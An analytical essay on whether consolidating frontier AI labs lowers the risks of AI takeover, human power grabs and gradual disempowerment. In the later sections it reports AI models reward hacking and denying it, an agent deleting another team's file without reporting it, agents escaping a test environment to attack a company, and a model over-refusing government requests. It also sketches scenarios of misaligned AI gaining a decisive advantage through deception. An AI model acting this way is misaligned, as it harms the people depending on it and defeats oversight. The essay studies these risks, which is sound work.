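# Consolidating frontier AI development, judged by the risk of fast AI takeover and by the risk of concentrated or lost human power

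## What consolidation means and the three dangers it is judged by

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the world's most capable AI models. Some people who worry about AI want fewer of these companies, whether through mergers, one government-run effort or a project shared by several countries. Consolidation is any step that leaves fewer independent organisations training frontier models. Its end point is a single project, where only one organisation trains frontier models within a country or an alliance.

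Suppose three leading labs ask a government for permission to merge. One adviser would allow it because she thinks AI systems might escape human control within weeks of becoming capable enough, and that labs neglect safety because they fear each other. With two rivals gone, the merged lab could spend longer testing a model before building the next. A second adviser would refuse because the merged lab would answer to one board, no competitor would have the expertise to expose what it does, and whoever directed its AI systems would control a workforce that nobody else could match. The two advisers could agree on every fact about the merger and still disagree about which danger is larger and how much the merger would change each one.

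The technologist and author Ramez Naam takes a position close to the second adviser's. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentration of power the greatest risk and says that many AI safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts the first adviser's point that a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, but still ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Forethought's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it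 would concentrate power.

### Forms of consolidation

To build a frontier model, a developer starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network predicts the next fragment a little better. This stage is called pre-training, and it has long been the expensive part. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on much less data, which turns it from a raw predictor into an assistant or a programmer. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used for training.

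Forethought's researchers call AI development centralised when only one project does pre-training. By this test, a government that vets every large training run but lets five companies carry them out has not centralised development. They chose the test because they worry about one body having sole control of a very powerful technology. The test could become less useful, though. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that progress will shift away from costly pre-training towards letting models compute for longer on each question, which more companies could afford. A monopoly on pre-training would then be worth less.

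The simplest form of consolidation is a merger of companies. The labs pool their staff, compute and model weights, and private owners stay in charge. Mergers can leave more than one lab; for example, five developers could become three.

In a national project, the state merges all of its country's frontier AI development into one program. In Project Fortress, a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, the US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives. The leading company secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. So a national project can still leave considerable power with the company that was ahead when it began.

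State ownership is different from consolidation, though the two are easily confused. President Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that this brought Trump close to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Such stakes would not change the number of labs, and even full nationalisation could leave several state-owned labs working separately. Calls for nationalisation often start from the second adviser's fear. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over because AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. People who fear concentrated private power may therefore end up asking for power to be concentrated further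 in the state.

An allied or international project would pool the work of several countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described one to his staff in October 2026, in a talk on how the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. Altman called this version the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, who had proposed an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), the main labs would merge, or send their research through one consortium that supplies models to the participating countries. Altman also described an ending he called terrible, in which nobody agrees to anything and one company builds AI that can improve itself, grows overwhelmingly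 rich and uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

Forethought sketches a fourth form, a monopoly on training only, that would leave most of the industry in place. One project does the pre-training and safety testing, and the law requires it to give many private companies access to models close to its best. Those companies fine-tune the models and compete to sell them. Customers would still have a choice of sellers, but every product would descend from the same few training runs. The weakness Forethought sees is that the project would sell access only for as long as the policy lasted, whereas today's labs do so because they would otherwise lose out to competitors.

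Altman would prefer oversight without consolidation, by a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese report on the same talk, explains that developers would stay separate but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once their models crossed a set level of capability. This is close to a common rule, meaning one limit on the pace of development that binds every developer while leaving them separate. A more recent proposal from Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman fits that definition better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of November that they want the labs to agree on how far beyond human ability AI may go, with safeguards in place before each step up.

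Common rules are the main alternative to merging. If a rule could slow the labs down, the first adviser would get much of what she wants from a merger, and the second would keep the rival labs and checks he wants. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures, takes this approach. The group expects the present race to end in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Its plan delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so the number of developers goes up.

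As of December 2026, a merger of the leaders would combine OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). The three already cooperate a little. Huxiu reports that they are setting up a standards body for frontier AI, due around the turn of the year, but still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to third parties. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The strongest developers outside the United States are Chinese, and a single Western project would leave them out.

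### Racing and takeoff

A lab is racing when it puts more into speed and less into safety than it would choose without competitors. It may do this even if it wants everyone to slow down, because it is unwilling to go first. In the same talk, Altman said he favoured international oversight, then told staff that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors.

The amount of racing depends on more than the number of labs. Forethought points out that competitors also scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Teams inside a single project can also race each other. Merging three labs into one therefore removes some racing, but perhaps less than you would expect from the drop in the number of labs.

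Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. The idea depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research produce better AI systems, which then do the research better. Nobody knows how strong the loop will be, and takeoff may last months or many years. 80,000 Hours argues that if the loop is strong, the first lab to automate its research could pull far ahead of everyone else. Other labs catch up if it is weak. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. A lab that gained one would end the competition without a merger.

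### Fast takeover, power grabs and gradual disempowerment

The first adviser fears AI systems and the second fears people. There is also a third danger, in which nobody takes anything.

| Danger | Who ends up in control | How quickly | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | Misaligned AI systems | Days to months | No person does; the AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant them to have |
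| Power grab | One person or a small group, through AI that obeys them | The seizure may be sudden, after years of preparation | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No person or group in particular, as AI systems take over more and more decisions | Step by step, with no decisive moment | No |

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Fast takeover by such systems is the standard catastrophe in writing on AI risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as misaligned systems acting abruptly to secure a decisive strategic advantage, possibly after a period of deception. The speed is frightening because a takeover completed in weeks would leave courts, voters and rival firms little time to respond, so nearly everything would depend on how careful the developer had been beforehand.

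In a power grab, people use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to do this. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but AI systems that replace them might never refuse. Some systems might also have a secret loyalty, meaning that they covertly serve one person or group against their official purpose. Forethought judges the risk significantly higher where a single project develops frontier AI, and advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, which the first adviser would say they do.

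An AI takeover and a human power grab can unfold in similar ways. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comparison of the two by Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher. In both, people build superhuman AI that seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned, seeks power and seizes it for itself, while in a power grab, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Because of this similarity, some precautions work against both dangers. For example, auditors can look for hidden goals in a model without knowing who put them there. A power grab can also lead to a takeover. Forethought describes a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear obedient, and who rules until the systems take power for themselves.

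Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could happen without any coordinated power-seeking, as incremental improvements in AI erode people's influence over the economy, the state and culture. They think these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The outcome might not look like a disaster at first. In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms but gradually lose almost all their influence over what the economy does. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

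A taxonomy of AI catastrophes, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single responsible actor or defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the reasoning behind such scenarios and identifies a shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose ground. That assumption might not hold under consolidation if a developer without rivals chose to slow down.

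Judging a merger requires treating power grabs and gradual disempowerment separately, although people often group them as "loss of human power". A power grab is carried out by a person or group that others, including rival labs, might catch or outmatch. Gradual disempowerment happens without anyone directing it, and rivalry may even make it worse, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI. The same merger could therefore make a power grab easier while slowing gradual disempowerment, or at least the part of it that comes from competition between labs.

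The boundary is blurred in practice. In the later years of the Project Fortress story, company executives are strong enough to seize the council but never do, because their AI systems already tilt every major decision their way. It would be hard to say when that became a power grab. *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, a forum post announcing the 80,000 Hours article, reports that some people who study concentrated power worry mostly about deliberate power-seeking and others about outcomes that nobody aims for. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure, some picture the head of a lab and others a head of state. Those worried about a lab head may see a national project as the remedy, since it gives officials authority over that person, while those worried about a head of state would see it as giving the most likely culprit the tools to seize power.

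## How frontier development could end up in one project

Some supporters of a single project argue that one is inevitable, so people should start early and build a good one. Forethought agrees that this would make sense if centralisation were certain, but does not think it is. The likelihood depends on how several labs could become one. Rivals might run out of money, one lab might leave the rest behind, the labs might agree to merge, or a government might force them together.

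### Rising costs

As training runs get more expensive, firms that cannot raise the money will drop out. If only one is left, its owners will control frontier development without having bought or beaten their rivals. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer labs, but not necessarily just one, mainly because of how revenue compares with cost.

Suppose training a frontier model costs $20 billion, and the whole market brings in $50 billion before that model goes out of date. Two labs that split the revenue equally would get $25 billion each and cover their costs, but three would get less than $17 billion each and lose money. In general, a second lab can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. There is still room for two labs if costs and revenue both grow tenfold, so rising costs don't necessarily leave only one.

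The calculation assumes that a second lab takes a share of the revenue without shrinking the total. But competitors usually cut prices. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give reasons to expect that here. They point out that the best models behave much alike and lose their value within months. Open-source and Chinese developers, only a few months behind, give similar models away. If price cuts shrank the market to $36 billion, two labs would take in $18 billion each and lose money, even though one lab alone could have made a profit. But free models would also limit what a monopolist could charge. Schneier and Sanders worry that OpenAI and Anthropic could both collapse, in which case neither would take over the market.

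Forethought also replies that competing labs may innovate enough to justify paying for training twice, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies. The antitrust reply is weaker here than it looks, because American law can block a merger but does not forbid a company from being the last one left after its rivals give up.

### One lab pulling ahead

A lab could also gain a decisive strategic advantage by automating its research first. Its executives would then be in control, unless a government took over the lab.

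Forethought is very concerned about this but thinks governments could prevent it. Outside overseers could monitor how the leading lab trains and uses its models. A law could require the lab to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Another could require it to sell rival labs the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best one. Rivals could then never fall more than a factor of ten behind. Forethought believes such measures, done well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

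But someone has to impose these rules before the gap opens. If takeoff lasted only a few months, a legislature that started work when it noticed the problem would probably finish too late. Selling weights also means more organisations have to protect them from theft.

### Merging by agreement

OpenAI made the best-known promise to leave the AGI race in its Charter, a statement of principles that the programmer Simon Willison dates to April 2018 in his history of the company's AGI clauses. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

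If OpenAI kept this promise, the leaders of the other project would end up in control. But OpenAI's leaders would decide when the promise applied. If Anthropic announced it was a year from AGI, for example, OpenAI would have to agree that Anthropic had the right values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed. It could dispute any of these if it preferred to keep competing.

The promise survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed an earlier plan. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside (index.vn, *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*). Willison (2026) noticed that another clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, appeared to end on 27 April.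 The promise to assist a rival still formally stands, but it would be unwise to plan around it, especially after Altman told his staff in October that OpenAI could not risk losing ground.

Distrust is another obstacle. Schneier and Sanders recall that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, started new labs because they feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. A merger of the three leading labs would require these founders to share control with one of the companies they had set out to counter. Investors would also have to agree on what each lab was worth, and competition authorities would have to allow the deal. A serious accident might change people's minds, or one lab might gain such a clear lead that the others saw no point in continuing.

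### State takeover and the Manhattan Project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has since called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The usual trigger for a government-led project is fear that China will build advanced AI first, and government officials would have the final say.

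Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She wants to give the US government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, while the commission's program would be dedicated to racing. She does find the comparison useful in one respect, because a US president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of a lab can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But a nuclear weapon kills directly and has no equivalent of a public release, which does its damage later, through the people who misuse the model.

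A secret national project would shrink this difference. If the project never released its best models, criminals could not misuse them so easily. A few people would then make the decisions for everybody, which would make AI more like the bomb in the way that worries Gibbons.

The Manhattan Project built most of its industry from nothing, but an AI version would have to absorb companies that already have investors and customers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, assumes that a determined government could rewrite any law that stood in its way. jhallard focuses on what would happen next, and warns that a lab, unlike a steel foundry, might not keep running under new managers, because its researchers can resign.

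Under current law, the obvious tool is the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national security. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* lists past uses such as propping up a California energy supplier in 2001 and stockpiling ventilators in 2020. These fall far short of taking over an industry. When President Truman tried to seize the steel industry in 1952, the Supreme Court stopped him. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's power over an AI lab depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides.

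Congress could authorise a seizure that the president cannot order alone, but the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners. That would be expensive, since investors are discussing trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. Wong and Shroff's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI* describes a cheaper "soft nationalization" already under way, in which the government gains influence through military contracts, board appointments and officials placed inside the labs.

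### The 2026 debate over public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half share in the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate approval. The commission would use its voting shares to block company decisions it thought harmful. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first dividend could exceed $1,000 per person.

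Like the stakes Trump floated, the bill would leave the number of labs unchanged, but it would give one commission a large stake in each of the biggest ones. Not everyone in the industry opposes public stakes. Fortune reports that Altman privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his proposal.

Supporters of nationalisation have different reasons. Ackerman argues that people outside the labs cannot tell whether AI researchers' warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors, and that the labs' owners have not earned anyone's trust. Schneier and Sanders (the data scientist, not the senator) would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if the market rejected them. They would run the labs' research as national laboratories and their data centres like public utilities, and they point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. They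 also want scientific cooperation to replace competing training runs. Their plan would fully consolidate the two labs if they began training models together, but Google would remain outside.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and government stakes. He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting firms try them, whereas public owners would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strongest against a government that favors particular firms or technologies, and it answers Ackerman's fears about safety less well.

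Whether public ownership brings democratic oversight, as Schneier and Sanders expect, depends on how the government in power wants to use AI. A dispute that began in late 2025 tested this without any change of ownership.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days on 24 February 2026 to drop both bans. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the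 Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later observed that labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied it was a danger, while using the Act implied it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. That evening Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network (Dubach, *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*).

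Hegseth invoked two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. She struck down the designation under one law, along with the wider bans. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

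Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military relies on reserves control over lawful uses. Lin's findings weaken this argument. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Still, a model's training can lead it to refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the refusals.

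The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority considered Anthropic's conduct regardless of its motives. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had written the law to stop saboteurs who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, the label could fit any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

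On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington ruling stands in the meantime.

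Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other labs now know how much a refusal can cost. Because there were several labs, Hegseth could punish Anthropic and still have many other vendors, as he told the company, and Anthropic could refuse without leaving the military with no AI. With a single project, a refusal would matter far more, and the government would have a much stronger reason to overrule it.

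### Whether a single project is inevitable

The last argument for inevitability is that governments will not leave such a powerful technology to private companies. Forethought agrees that the US government will very likely want heavy involvement, but thinks it can get this through defence contracts and partnerships with companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. The Pentagon wanted more control over how it used AI, and when Anthropic refused, it turned to another supplier. Being able to switch suppliers gives a government a reason to keep several labs in business. But contracting does not guarantee several projects, since the Manhattan Project was a single project that relied heavily on private contractors.

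Forethought answers the arguments from scale, decisive advantage and government interest separately, but these pressures could together produce a single project even if none of them would alone. Rising costs might cut the field to three labs, and one of them might then automate its research and pull ahead. A government that had been content to buy from all three might then take over the leading lab because it feared the company's executives or wanted the lead for itself.

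Even so, centralisation is not inevitable. Forethought calls it plausible, and two years after Forethought published its note, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still competing. Anyone who wants a single project therefore has to show that it would be safer than several labs, rather than just say that it is coming anyway.

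## Whether fewer developers means fewer chances of a fatal mistake

The simplest argument for a single project has nothing to do with competition. If any lab could cause a catastrophe by accident, fewer labs would mean fewer chances of one. Say there are *n* labs, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens at the others. One lab avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe is therefore:

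1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five labs each have an independent 5% chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. With three labs it is 14%, and with one it is 5%. Merging all five into one would therefore cut the risk by more than three-quarters, even if nobody became more careful.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so these figures only illustrate the argument. The result also depends on whether *n* counts labs or dangerous models, because a merged lab would have the staff and compute of all five. If it used them to build five dangerous models instead of one, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, the total would be 23% again. Merging helps most when it stops five labs from each building much the same model and taking the same risk five times. But the more alike their work is, the less likely their failures are to be independent.

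### Shared flaws

If the labs use the same methods, a flaw in those methods could make all of them fail. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the standard way of making AI systems safe does not work on very capable models, in which case every lab causes a catastrophe. Each lab also has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake of its own. One lab's total risk is still about 5%, but the total for five labs is about 9%, down from 23% if their risks were independent. Merging the five labs into one then reduces the risk by 4 percentage points instead of 18. If all the danger came from the shared flaw, merging would not reduce the risk at all.

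Models from different companies share some faults, such as reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

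*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found much the same across 22 models. In the basic version of the test, 37% of the passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating.

A likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for getting results. All the leading developers use it, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating. A merged lab would therefore inherit at least this weakness. But separate labs would not necessarily all fail together, because some may control the weakness much better than others.

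### Careful and careless labs

If four careful labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and one careless lab has a 20% chance, all independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98⁴, or about 26%. Most of that risk comes from the careless lab. A merger's effect on the risk therefore depends on which labs join and whose practices the merged lab keeps.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
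|---|---|
| Five separate labs, one of them careless | 26% |
| The careful labs merge and the careless one stays out | 22% |
| All five merge and follow the careless lab's practices | 20% |
| All five stay separate, but the careless lab becomes as careful as the others | 10% |
| All five merge and follow the careful labs' practices | 2% |

Merging only the careful labs does little to reduce the risk of a fatal mistake, and they may well be the labs most willing to merge for safety. If the careless lab joins, the effect depends largely on who runs the merged lab. The leading lab would have the strongest claim to run it, as in the Project Fortress story, but it might be leading because it spent the least time on testing. Raising the careless lab's standards would bring about two-thirds of the benefit of the best merger while keeping every lab independent.

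The security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of developers in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward hacking test of 20 models, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

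| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Safeguards against misuse also vary widely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

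Neither test measures a lab's chance of causing a catastrophe. Cheating may matter beyond the test. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a good score for one model is weak evidence that its developer is careful in general. OpenAI has the lowest score, yet it had one of the year's worst incidents in July, when its agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

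The table also shows that models from the same company can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. Some of these gaps probably reflect progress, as with Claude Opus 5 and its successor. But Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon only six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Putting labs under one owner would therefore not make all their models equally safe. Someone would have to set a safety standard and hold back the models that fell short, which a regulator could also do with separate labs.

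### The most optimistic lab decides

Even equally careful labs can disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and if each lab decides for itself, one optimistic lab is enough for the model to be released. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes and names this problem. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

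In their model, an action has a true value, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each actor estimates this value with random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Everyone means well, and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The formula is the same as before, except that *p* is now the chance of an honest misjudgment.

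The curse is worst for actions that are only moderately bad. If the true value were −3, the chance that any of five actors would go ahead would be less than 1%, because hardly anyone makes an error that large. So the curse matters more for AI if expert judgments of the danger are very unreliable, and there are signs that they are. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio (2023) recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that he and Hinton signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and that LeCun publicly disagreed.

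A single project would remove the unilateralist's curse because only one actor would decide. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule with the same effect, under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule removes the curse but leaves the group subject to that person's errors and biases. In the example with five actors, having one decision-maker would reduce the chance of wrongly going ahead from 58% to 16%. A majority vote would reduce it to 3%, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. Five labs that obeyed a majority vote would therefore be safer than one lab, provided their errors were independent.

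A vote among AI labs might still lean towards going ahead, because researchers who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build would have no lab and therefore no vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the only reason some people can't take an action is that they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means.

Labs could also correct for the curse without voting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't afflict every group of actors, because a sensible actor who finds that nobody else has gone ahead will wonder whether the others know better. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, with four actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value to be above 1, instead of above zero. In the example, this would cut the chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%. But companies that are racing each other would need unusual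 restraint to do this.

Another objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice to conform might have done harm in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is stronger for disclosures like Ellsberg's than for the release of a dangerous model, which may be irreversible. Consolidation would reduce both releases and disclosures, the latter because a single project has no rival whose staff could recognise and publicise its mistakes.

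### A single point of failure

All the calculations so far treat any lab's failure as fatal, but Bengio thinks it need not be. He proposes several non-profit labs in different democracies, which would build AI systems to defend people against rogue ones. Governments would provide most of the money, but the labs would be independent of them, and an umbrella organisation would set common safety standards. The labs would share their advances with each other and keep them secret from everyone else. They would not be allowed to use their AI to seek military or economic dominance.

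His main reason is that a single lab would be a single point of failure. If that lab built a rogue AI, there would be no system of similar strength to oppose it. If several labs shared their progress, the rogue AI would face other systems at least as capable. He also expects research to go better when groups try different approaches, because if a safety method failed at one lab, another lab might have an alternative.

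If five independent labs each have a 5% chance of building a rogue AI, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The other labs would need to stop nearly four in five of these failures for five labs to be as safe as one, and nobody has shown that defensive AI could do this. Bengio's labs would also have to decide how much to share. If they share too little, one may pull ahead of the rest, but if they all adopt the same methods, the defending systems may have the same flaw as the rogue one. Each extra lab is also another place where someone could steal a model.

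Rivals can also be useful before anything goes wrong. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that public comparisons will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If there were only one project, testers could still examine its models, but they would have no other current models to compare them with. A cheating rate of 15% might look like the best anyone could do if no other developer had reached 1%.

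Supporters of a single project can reply that it could contain several independent teams. One might build a model, another might try to make it fail, and a third might pursue a different approach to safety. This would keep some of the variety that Bengio wants, while only one organization could release a model.

It is difficult to keep the teams independent, especially once AI agents do much of the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the cheating rate reached 94% when the teammate's work had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

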